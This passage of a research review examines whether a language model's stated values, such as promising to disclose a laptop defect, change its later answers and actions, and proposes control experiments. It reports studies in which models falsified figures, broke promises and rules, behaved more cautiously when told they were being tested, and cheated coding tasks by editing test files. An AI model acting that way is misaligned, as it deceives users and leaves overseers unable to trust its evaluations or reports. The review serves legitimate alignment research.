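The weak transfer account can be correct about a model's actions even if the self-consistency account is correct about its statements. A model might repeat its view of honesty through ten more questions and then sell the laptop without mentioning the battery. Evidence that one answer influences the next therefore doesn't show whether an answer influences an action. Different accounts may also apply to different models, since the first measurement may affect the second for one reason in a small open model and for another in a large commercial one.

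### Control conditions

To separate the accounts, a researcher changes one feature of the first exchange and leaves the sale as it was.

**The same answer from someone else.** The researcher can put "Yes, I would disclose it" in the user's turn, or tell the model that another model said it. If disclosure still rises to 75%, the effect doesn't depend on the answer being the model's own.

Moving an answer into the user's turn changes its author and also brings in the user's wishes. A user who says that sellers should disclose defects is also expressing a wish, and the model may go along with it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes deferring to a cited source from agreeing with a user. Its prompts for the two also differ in wording and position, so the experiment includes separate controls for these differences. Crediting the answer to another model keeps the user's wishes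 out of the prompt, but the other model may seem more or less reliable than the one under test.

Telling a model that it wrote something can also have a different effect from having it write the text in the conversation. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models a wrong argument, either without a source or with a note saying the model had written it in an earlier session. The note raised the average rate at which models gave up correct answers from 48.7% to 55.7%, with increases ranging from 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. They attribute this to self-consistency, but they didn't test a note naming another model as the author, so any named source might have made the argument more persuasive. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), statements about who wrote a piece of code barely changed models' ratings of it, but ratings shifted strongly when the model had generated the code earlier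 in the conversation. A researcher who only labels text as the model's own may therefore miss an effect that occurs when the model generates it in the conversation.

**A question without an answer.** The user asks about disclosure but starts the sale before the model can reply, or the experimenter replaces the reply with a neutral placeholder, such as the "xx" that Kumaran and colleagues used. The model then has no earlier answer to be consistent with, so any increase in disclosure must come from the question, either because it reveals that the model is being tested or because it brings up honesty.

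The researcher asks about an unrelated value, such as whether the model would protect a customer's privacy, and then runs the laptop sale. This keeps the sale second and still suggests that someone is interested in the model's values. If disclosure rises as much as it does after the honesty question, the model may be behaving better in general because it suspects a test, or it may be acting in line with a broad picture of itself as ethical. Because either is possible, a stricter comparison would add a neutral question, such as one about the model's preferred writing style.

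In a test with **an inserted answer that opposes the usual one**, the experimenter writes "No, I would only mention it if the buyer asked" as the reply of a model that normally promises to disclose. Disclosure should fall below 60% if the model follows the inserted answer, but rise as before if the question alone causes the change.

The result is easier to interpret if the inserted answer is believable. Gemma rejected most of the wrong answers in the even-number task, which shows that a model may not stick to words in its turn that are plainly wrong. The results on code ratings suggest that an inserted answer might also affect the model less than one it generated. The experimenter should therefore add a condition that inserts the model's usual answer, to learn whether insertion itself weakens the effect.

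One control for the reverse order, in which the model acts before it describes its values, compares a chosen act with an ordered one. The user either tells the seller to disclose the defect or says only that disclosing it would be helpful and leaves the decision to the seller. Lehr and colleagues argue that if context alone caused the change, there would be no reason for it to be bigger after a choice. Cummins and colleagues reply that offering a choice also changes the wording, and small differences in wording often have large and unexpected effects on models. A researcher could reduce this problem by using many phrasings of both the choice and the order.

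Letting a model decide freely causes another problem, because the runs in which it chooses honesty may differ from the rest in other ways. In the experiments on people and on GPT-4o, the researchers avoided most of this problem by offering a nominal choice while making clear which option they needed.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions for a seller that discloses in 60% of fresh sales and usually says it would disclose. It uses the strict form of context conditioning. All rows except the last concern the disclosure rate.

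| Condition | Self-consistency | Context conditioning | Test recognition | Weak transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, and answers "yes" itself | Rises | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Same answer in the user's turn | Little change | Rises as much | Rises as much | Little change |
| Same answer credited to another model | Little change | Rises as much | Rises as much | Little change |
| Asked, but no answer | Little change | Rises less | Rises as much | Little change |
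| Asked about an unrelated value | Little change, unless it supports a general self-image | Little change | Rises if any sign of a test improves behavior | Little change |
| Inserted "no" in the model's turn | Falls | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Chosen honest act against an ordered one | Self-report changes more after the choice | No difference, apart from effects of wording | No larger change after the choice | Little change after either |

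When researchers simply ask and then test, they get the comparison in the first row, which can't distinguish between self-consistency, context conditioning and test recognition. In the two rows where someone else gives the answer, self-consistency and context conditioning predict different results, but context conditioning and test recognition predict the same one. With an inserted "no", test recognition predicts a different result from the other two, which agree with each other. If an unanswered question changes nothing, that fits both self-consistency and weak transfer, so the result is informative only if an answered question does have an effect.

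A researcher who can run only three conditions besides the fresh sale should therefore use an ordinary question and answer, the same answer credited to another model, and an inserted "no", because each account alone predicts a different pattern across those three. Testing for a mixture of accounts would also require the unanswered question. Suppose disclosure is 60% in a fresh sale, 68% after an unanswered question, 70% after a "yes" credited to another model, and 75% after the model's own "yes". The question would then account for 8 points of the 15-point increase, the content of the answer for 2, and the model's authorship for 5. This division assumes that position has no separate effect, that the three influences add up, and that crediting the answer to another model changes only who seems to have given it.

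## Whether an earlier answer pulls the next one toward it

The simplest carryover is from one answer to another, with no action involved. A model acting as a seller that has just said honesty matters more than profit might become more likely to say it would disclose a failing battery, whether or not it then does so in a sale.

Two related answers can also agree without either influencing the other. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared models' answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Across more than 300 topics, large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, though the models were less consistent on controversial topics. Such agreement may come entirely from training. To detect carryover, a researcher has to change the first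 answer and see whether the second changes.

### Measuring the pull

Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. He chose 120 entities (30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each group. For chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, an art form, physically demanding, dangerous, or mainly a hobby. Any of the six can come first and any of the other five second, which makes 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

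In the main version, a system prompt told the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

He expressed these as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Log-odds are zero when the two are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. The effect of the first answer, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is a difference between two log-odds:

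coupling = (log-odds of Yes on the second question after "Yes") − (log-odds of Yes on the second question after "No")

Suppose the first question is whether chess is a sport and the second is whether it is physically demanding. If the model gives Yes a probability of 80% after an inserted "Yes", the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If it gives Yes 60% after an inserted "No", they are 0.41. The coupling is then 0.98, and the positive sign means that the first answer pulled the second in its own direction. (These probabilities are invented.)

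Log-odds exaggerate differences between answers that are already nearly certain. A rise from 99% to 99.9% gives a coupling of 2.31, although the model would say Yes almost every time in both cases. In about two thirds of the tested pairs, the 19 models trained to follow instructions answered the second question with at least 99% certainty when asked it alone. The change in probability is easier to interpret. Switching the first answer moved the probability of Yes on the second question, up or down, by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it moved by an average of 71 points.

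### Why the second answer often moves the other way

The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to 100% in Qwen3-0.6B. It was below half in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, so in those models an earlier "Yes" usually made another "Yes" less likely than an earlier "No" did. The three base models, which were trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, had shares of 63%, 74% and 93%.

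A model can show negative coupling and still be consistent. Someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. If the model's probability of answering Yes to the hobby question is 30% after "Yes, it is a sport" and 50% after "No", the coupling is −0.85, and the model has followed the meaning of its first answer. By contrast, a model that becomes more likely to call a tomato a vegetable after calling it a fruit is probably just repeating itself. Coupling measures only whether one Yes makes another more likely, so positive coupling in 100% of question pairs is more suspicious than positive coupling in 40%.

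The meaning of the questions can't explain the lowest shares of positive coupling, however. The questions about social groups ask whether most of their members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, overpaid, and concerned with the public good. Except for the "overpaid" question, a Yes to any of these should make a Yes to the others more plausible. Those pairs alone make up about a sixth of the total, but only 12% of all pairs had positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In at least some of them, the second answer must have moved against what the first one suggested.

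The system prompt also made a large difference in this model. Armstrong reran six models in two ways, once with a prompt describing a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, and once as a survey with True and False in place of Yes and No.

| Share of pairs with positive coupling | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant | Survey with True or False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% | 18% |
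| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it (compressed version) | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | 46% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 56% | 59% | 35% |

The jump from 12% to 81% must come from the role the prompt assigned, because whether chess can be both a sport and a hobby doesn't depend on who is answering. The other models changed much less between the two roles. A finding that a model's answers become more alike, or more different, may therefore hold only for the prompt used in that test.

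Kang found similar instability in the same Qwen model. He also inserted each possible first answer, using question pairs mostly from old opinion polls, to test the QQ equality, a rule about how often two answers disagree in each order. In 13 of the pairs, the answer options were labeled A and B, and he ran each of these pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time. For each pair, he measured how much the probability of a given answer to each question changed when that question came second instead of first, then added the two changes, for a maximum total of 2. One pair's total was 1.46 with one lettering and 0.03 with the other. Swapping the letters didn't change what any option meant, but it changed the total by more than 0.3 in eight of the 13 pairs.

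The role also mattered. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year raised the total from 0.01 to 1.00 for one pair and lowered it from 0.98 to 0.11 for another. A researcher who asks a model several value questions in one chat could easily mistake such an effect for a property of the model's values. Swapping the labels and trying a second system prompt would expose many such cases.

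### The direction inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers that later tokens can draw on. Armstrong inserted "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers to the same question, then subtracted the list for "No" from the list for "Yes". He calls the difference a commitment direction, which points from No to Yes.

Armstrong calculated an arrow for each question before the model saw any second question. When the arrows of two questions pointed in similar directions, the coupling between the questions tended to be more positive. On entities he had set aside for testing, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a fairly good prediction from so little information.

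He then averaged the arrows into a single direction for each model and removed it by setting the model's position along that direction to its average for ordinary text. He did this at every token, across a range of layers, and left the rest of the numbers unchanged. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction in the same way left at least 75% of it in the instruction-tuned models. The second answer therefore seems to depend mostly on a general signal of having said Yes or No, with little detail about chess or tomatoes.

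The same signal can push the answers to different second questions in different directions. When Armstrong added a fixed amount of it to the conversations with an inserted "No", the second answer moved toward No for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. He could usually predict the coupling well from how the second question responded to the signal, but poorly from how strongly the first question produced it. Training a model as an assistant seems to change how it uses its earlier answers, though the comparison includes only three base models.

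Removing the "commitment direction" also changed answers to questions that Armstrong asked on their own, with no earlier answer to be committed to, so the name overstates what the experiment shows. With his least damaging method, which left the first token of the conversation untouched, at least 90% of answers stayed on the same side in 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but only 60% did in Qwen3-1.7B and 66% in Qwen3-4B. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

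### What an inserted "Yes" leaves open

Armstrong describes the effect as self-commitment, but he placed the first answer only in the model's own turn, never in the user's turn or credited to another model. The results therefore fit self-consistency and context conditioning equally well. An experimenter could have the user give the first answer and check whether removing the same direction still abolishes the effect. Test recognition is a poor explanation of the coupling, because both conversations contain the same first question and give the same hint that someone is testing the model.

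One of the two inserted answers usually contradicts what the model would have said. If it normally calls a tomato a fruit, then in one of the two conversations it appears to have denied this. The coupling compares the inserted answers only with each other, so it can't show whether the expected answer or the unexpected one changed the model's next answer. A third conversation with a neutral placeholder in the model's turn would help separate the two effects.

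Because the answers were one word long, the test doesn't show what happens after a longer answer. A model that has written a paragraph about why sellers should be honest has more to be consistent with than one that has only answered "Yes". Armstrong also switched off the written reasoning that some of the Qwen models can produce. Yes/no questions miss partial changes, such as a move from "I would always mention the battery" to "I would mention it if the buyer asked". Finally, none of the questions asked the model about its own values. Most were about matters such as chess and lawyers, with the model playing a member of the public.

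### Probability judgments in two orders

Some of these gaps are smaller in an experiment where the models generated every answer themselves and gave percentages. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated three things within one conversation:

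- the prior, or how likely it is that the man is the doctor (and the woman the nurse) before any further information
- the posterior, or how likely this is after learning that one of them, say the man, has performed surgery
- the likelihoods, or what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery

Half of the conversations put the likelihoods first and half put them last. Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 conversations where they came first, and a median of 95% where they came last. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the orders) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o, and 0.33 for the 294 people who did the same task in a 2019 study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji.

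The likelihoods show why Claude's answer went to 100%. Both models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Claude's median prior was about 67%, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the following posterior if a share *D* of male doctors and a share *N* of male nurses perform surgery:

posterior = 0.67 × *D* / (0.67 × *D* + 0.33 × *N*)

If *N* is zero, the posterior is 100% whatever *D* is, so a model that has just said that nurses never operate must, to be consistent, say that the person who operated is certainly the doctor. When the likelihoods came last, Claude often answered 95% and then gave a likelihood inconsistent with that answer.

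The order effect therefore made Claude's answers more coherent. A researcher who used separate conversations to avoid all order effects would have recorded the less coherent answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the model's earlier answer caused the improvement. The likelihood question itself may have drawn attention to the fact that nurses don't operate, and putting it first also moved the posterior question from second to third. Including the likelihood question without having the model answer it would help separate these explanations.

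Vitali and Banaji repeated the task with a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control. Asking for the likelihoods first again changed both models' estimates, but this time it had no such effect on people. Because the human result differs between the two scenarios, it is too early to conclude that order affects only models. Both models were also more than a year old when the study appeared.

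In one part of the second experiment, earlier answers seem to have had no influence on later ones. After the pilot task and some unrelated trivia, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every item and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 or 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used similar reasoning about sex and occupation themselves.

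An earlier pilot study collected the same ratings without the probability task, and the median combined scores were also 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Reasoning about a pilot evidently did not make either model more lenient toward Person X. These were separate studies, but the ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so they had plenty of room to rise.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because in the hospital task both models said that nurses never perform surgery. If so, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery must be doctors, and Person X is mistaken. A model can then mark the statement as inaccurate without contradicting itself, though it may still be harsher than the mistake deserves, particularly in Claude's case.

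### Keeping or abandoning a first choice

A second question can also invite the model to reconsider its first answer. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues on the latitudes of cities, Gemma received advice attributed to a fictitious second model. When the advice gave the opposite answer, Gemma switched in 39.2% of cases if its own first answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with those calculated from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident that the latitude is option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. Its confidence in b should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a reaction that strong would lower its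 confidence to about 37%, and it would switch to a.

Even worthless advice could have this effect. With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this information. Yet when such advice contradicted Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence in that answer was below 77%. Advice that agreed with the answer had an effect only slightly larger than it should have. Simple deference can't explain this difference, because it should have inflated the effect of agreement as well. Kumaran and colleagues argue for two separate tendencies, one toward keeping a visible answer and one toward overreacting to contradiction.

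GPT-4o also overreacted to contradiction, but the researchers could not check this in o1-preview because they had no way to measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, which ended that part of the comparison. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with a right answer, which value questions usually lack. If the pattern does extend to values, a model that says it would tell a buyer about the battery may repeat this when asked again neutrally, then abandon it when someone remarks that most sellers would keep quiet. The wording of the second question would then matter as much as whether the first answer is visible.

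A model can also commit itself before it has all the facts. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes conversations in which a user supplies the details of a task over several turns and the model replies after each one. By the final turn, the model has the same information as if the user had put everything in one message, so a reliable model should give about the same distribution of answers in both cases:

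π(*y* | *h*) ≈ π(*y* | *c*)

Here π is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, *h* is the conversation spread over several turns, and *c* is the single complete message. The paper calls it "self-anchored drift" when the model's early replies pull its final answer away from what the complete information supports. For example, a model selling a laptop might say it is in good condition after reading about its screen and keyboard, then still describe it too favorably after reading about its battery.

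Unlike Armstrong's "Yes" and "No", these early replies are the model's own. But spreading a task over several turns also breaks up the information, which could change the final answer even if the model had said nothing in between. To measure the effect of the replies alone, an experimenter could keep the user's messages unchanged and replace each early reply with a neutral acknowledgment.

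## Whether stating a value changes a later action

The experiments on successive answers don't show whether an answer can also change an action. A direct test would compare laptop sales that follow a question about disclosure with sales that don't.

We found no preprint that makes this comparison for a value, though one may exist, so the evidence is indirect. The closest experiments either lack a control group that wasn't asked the question or replace the model's own answer with text someone else wrote.

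### Asking every model first

The closest design is in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether an AI agent still behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model. In each of 5,760 runs, the researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace scenario with several options, at least one of which followed the rules, and finally challenged its choice. The runs used three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and scenarios from 12 regulated fields.

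Another model scored each opening statement from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment). Every statement scored 4 or 5. After the challenge, the models in the standard set-up still followed the rules in 93.8% (GLM), 94.5% (DeepSeek) and 97.1% (Gemma) of runs.

It is unclear whether the opening statements caused these high rates of compliance, because no run left out the question. The system prompt also contained the rules, and in half of the scenarios it included an explicit order to follow them. The statements varied too little to show whether the models complied more often after a firmer commitment.

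Dropping the opening question from one condition would have provided the missing comparison. That comparison might still have shown no effect, because the models had little room to improve. By the rough conversion used earlier for human studies, an effect of 0.14 would raise a compliance rate of 94% only to about 95%, and 480 runs per model in each condition would usually be too few to detect a difference that small. A direct test needs scenarios that the model fails more often, such as the laptop sale, where the disclosure rate was 60%.

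Asking a question that doesn't invite a pledge would also help. Blandfort and Pawar asked models in how many of 100 situations they would put one value before another, and told them to answer 0 or 100 only if they were certain. If such answers vary between runs, a researcher can check whether the model behaves differently after a high prediction than after a low one.

The measured effect can also depend on the comparison group. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), some agents received an instruction partway through a task to commit to a reasoning strategy, others received neutral text of the same length, and a third group received no added text. Agents given the instruction behaved less variably than those given neutral text. Their behavior was only 15% less variable than that of agents given no added text, and this difference was not statistically significant. The neutral text may have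 had an effect of its own, so a test of the value question should have two control groups, one asked an unrelated question and one asked nothing.

### Steering a model with its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its system prompt. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between this stated ranking and the one implied by the model's choices. Adding the ranking often lowered agreement, and it consistently did so for the Claude models. Some models improved, but only modestly, including small ones such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

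They compare this with a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which similar steering improved agreement by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six. Long lists of values may be harder for models to apply. But the sets also differed in content, so length may not be the whole explanation.

A ranking in a system prompt is very different from an answer the model has just given, partly because no model ever stated its ranking. Mahajan and colleagues calculated the rankings from paired comparisons, in which the models could also answer that two values were equal or that it depended on the situation. The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The calculation left those answers out, so a model that had mostly answered "it depends" could still end up with a strict order.

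They then used a prompt that instructed the model to follow the ranked values in strict order and always choose the action supported by the higher-ranked one. The prompt didn't mention that the ranking came from the model's own answers, so the steering experiment tests obedience to an instruction more than commitment to stated values.

The ranking was also much more general than a promise about a particular choice, such as "Yes, I would mention the battery." A seller who has said that "truthfulness comes before creativity" still has to work out whether truthfulness requires mentioning the battery when a buyer asks only about the screen.

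Even a fall in agreement doesn't prove that a model ignored the ranking. Several values could support the same action in a dilemma, and choosing that action counted as a win for all of them. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first and creativity last, and both values support the same action in many dilemmas. If the model followed the prompt perfectly, it would choose that action every time, and each choice would count as a win for creativity as well as truthfulness. The ranking calculated from its choices would then differ from the one it had followed.

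Kang and colleagues used text that was closer to a model's own history. Their standard set-up described the agent as one for which rules are non-negotiable and included three invented first-person memories of resisting pressure. Without the description and memories, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, while the other two models showed no detectable change. Adding an instruction to stay true to this documented identity made no detectable difference in any of the three models.

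Describing what an agent is like can therefore influence what some models do. But the memories also give worked examples of how to respond to pressure, which would have helped even if they had been about someone else. Attributing the same memories to a colleague would show whether it matters that they are the agent's own.

### What a persona changes

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a description of an agreeable character to adopt (a persona) and measured its effect on a personality questionnaire and a test of sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the model judged a moral dilemma on its own, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. The researchers counted the model as sycophantic if it changed its answer to match the user's.

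The persona clearly affected the questionnaire but hardly affected the test. The analysis used the scores to predict whether the model had been given the persona, so its coefficients don't measure how far the persona moved each score. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95 (*p* < .001), which means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, other things being equal. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03 (*p* = .67), so the same difference multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

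Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with three ways of writing the persona. The coefficient for agreeableness stayed between about 3.6 and 4.4, while the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. At least one sycophancy result was statistically significant, so the persona may have affected behavior in some versions. A second persona, high in self-control, raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game.

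These results support the weak-transfer account, since the same text changed what the models said about themselves much more reliably than what they did. However, the experiment assumes that an agreeable model should be sycophantic, because agreeable people tend to be. A model could reasonably play a warm, considerate character who follows its own moral judgment, in which case there is no inconsistency. The laptop question avoids this problem because it concerns the same act as the sale.

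Like the ranking, the persona is an instruction from someone else, so the experiment can't show whether the model's own statement would have more influence. The twelve models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Han and colleagues mainly studied models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, and reasoning can make a considerable difference.

### Reasoning about the choice before making it

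*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests what happens when a model writes about the ethics of a situation immediately before acting. In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients waited an average of 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus would pay for Dana's job. When asked which option Dana should choose, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favored reporting the true figure. In separate runs, the model played Dana and had to reply with only the letter of an option. It chose to report a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

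In another part of the study, the model could write up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before choosing. In the comparison runs, it had the same limit but only restated the situation. Both used scenarios that had already pushed the model toward breaking a norm. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the violating option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and by 35.0 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two results can't be compared directly, because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs and Llama did so in 90%.

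This is the best evidence that a model's own words about right and wrong can change its next action in the same context. But the model may simply have used the reasoning to reach a better decision. It didn't first state a value and then have to choose whether to act on it.

In OLMo-3, adding one sentence to the restatement to name the relevant norm lowered the probability of a violation by 2.5 points. This was about a third of the effect of reasoning, though the estimate is imprecise (18% to 64%). Naming a norm doesn't commit the model to anything, so this part of the effect seems to come from reminding the model of the norm. The rest could come from weighing the considerations, staying consistent with a conclusion the model had written down, or both.

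Reasoning also didn't always make models act in the more caring way. In a separate set of scenarios, following a written approval procedure would cause a loss to someone who wasn't present, and openly departing from it would prevent the loss. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned first, it switched from one of these options to the other in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of them it switched to following the procedure. If the laptop shop had a written policy against volunteering defects, asking the seller to think about its duties might therefore make it less likely to disclose them.

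Not every study finds that reasoning helps. Reblitz-Richardson notes that Rakshit and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before acting did not by itself make models' actions match their stated values. The models in that study wrote free-text responses instead of choosing lettered answers, and there was no comparison group that wrote something else first.

### Promises and earlier stands

A promise to act is closer to the laptop example than a general statement about values is. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models play games in which each decides how much of a 20-token budget to contribute to a group. Alibaba's Qwen contributed nothing when there were no messages and no manager. When it could send messages, it made 143 explicit promises, for example to contribute 15 tokens. It broke 13.3% of them, far more than any other model did, but it still kept most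 of them.

The promises may not have caused Qwen's contributions. A player may announce a contribution it was going to make anyway, perhaps because messages from others had persuaded it. Some of the games also added managers, enforcement and wages, which could have affected contributions. Isolating the effect of promising would require some players to receive the same messages without being able to send any.

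*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines how one action affects a later one. After the model had followed a rule, a manager ordered it to break it. In one setting, DeepSeek kept following the rule in 25% of cases if it had faced no pressure the first time, and in 95% if it had already resisted a manager's pressure. The paper attributes this difference to commitment. But a model may resist strong pressure once because the case is clear to it, and it would then probably resist again even if it could not see its earlier refusal.

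Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain in this way. After a neutral follow-up question, it corrected 62% of its spontaneous violations but only 20% of those that an employee had encouraged with an argument about cost. Violations that needed no encouragement should, if anything, be harder to reverse. However, the employee's argument was probably still in the conversation and may have continued to influence the model. An experimenter could test this by removing the argument and keeping the violation.

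### Telling a model that someone is testing it

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used a very different method, changing models' behavior by telling them they were being tested. Each of 20 models took the role of a national leader deciding whether to launch a war, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described five features of the war as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with one sentence added at the start of the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

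The added sentence lowered average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). Willingness fell in all 20 models. The fall ranged from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ended up almost at zero. The panel included much newer models than the persona experiment did, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The added sentence also changed how much each feature mattered. The table gives the effect of changing a feature from low to high, measured in standard deviations of the ratings so that the smaller spread of ratings with the sentence doesn't distort the comparison.

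| Feature changed from low to high | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Models that had been reminded of human values gave safer answers. The main change was that they gave less weight to the chance of success and to domestic support. They also gave less weight to military victims, and the small increase in weight for civilian victims was not statistically significant.

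This supports the test-recognition account because that account requires models to respond differently when they have reason to think someone is testing them. It doesn't show commitment, because the models said nothing about their values before rating the war and so had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Chupilkin's result shows that a fall of this size can occur without a prior statement of values. A researcher who had asked "Do you value human life?" before the ratings, and found the same fall, might have concluded that the models were acting consistently with their answers.

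The result doesn't rule out context conditioning, however. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, and Chupilkin didn't vary "tested", "alignment" and "human values" separately. Announcing a test of something else, such as the ability to follow a format, would help distinguish a response to being tested from a response to the topic. Chupilkin also says that the experiment doesn't establish deception. A model can answer more cautiously under scrutiny without hiding anything.

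It is also unclear how much of the effect an ordinary value question would produce. Asking "Would you tell a buyer about a hidden defect?" is a much weaker hint of a test than announcing one. Reblitz-Richardson found only a small effect even when prompts described the scenarios as an internal safety evaluation. With no incentive to break the norm, the gap between how OLMo-3 acted and how it judged shrank by about one percentage point, and the part of the gap caused by an incentive didn't detectably change. But the gap would also stay the same if the description made the model's actions and judgments more cautious by the same amount, so these results are weaker evidence against test recognition than they first appear.

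### The accounts these results favor

Of the four accounts, test recognition has the clearest experimental support, because adding one sentence changed the behavior of every model in a large, recent panel. No one has yet tested whether a value question also leads models to think they are being tested. The unanswered-question control would help to show this.

The weak-transfer account fits the results for general descriptions. A persona changed questionnaire answers far more reliably than behavior, and a ranking of 16 values often failed to make choices match it. But the account doesn't fit every kind of text, because reasoning about a particular choice reduced violations, and so did a sentence naming the relevant norm. Text about the choice at hand may have more influence than text about what the model is like in general. If so, "Would you tell the buyer about the battery?" is more likely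 to change what the model does in the sale than "How much do you value honesty?" This is still a hypothesis, because the pattern comes from comparing studies with different models and tasks. A direct test should include both questions.

Self-consistency has strong support when the second measurement is another answer rather than an action. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a moral position they had not favored when asked without the prompt, and varied whose judgment the prompt said it was. GPT-4o adopted the position in 91% of cases when told it was the model's own earlier judgment, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Attributing the position to the model had a much smaller effect in newer models. No experiment has yet shown the same difference for an action that follows a value statement. The results on promises and on resisting pressure are compatible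 with self-consistency, but each has other plausible explanations.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models choosing a letter or giving a number. Chupilkin's measure is arguably a self-report, since the models only rated their willingness to start a war. A model acting as a seller has to write several messages, answer questions and decide when to bring up the battery. An earlier "yes" might have less influence on this task because the choice is never presented as plainly as in a list of options, or it might have more because the model has more chances to bring up the battery.

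Studies of more realistic actions show that models' words and actions can diverge, but they don't vary what the model said beforehand. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used 200 dilemmas per model to measure how willing five models said they were to take shortcuts. In a separate study, the same models attempted coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, and some cheated by editing the test file or writing code to satisfy a faulty test. Across the five models and three levels of pressure, stated willingness and cheating were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.30, *p* = .27), though with just 15 data points, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Because the models answered the dilemmas in a separate study, the result doesn't show whether they would have cheated less if they had just rejected shortcuts.

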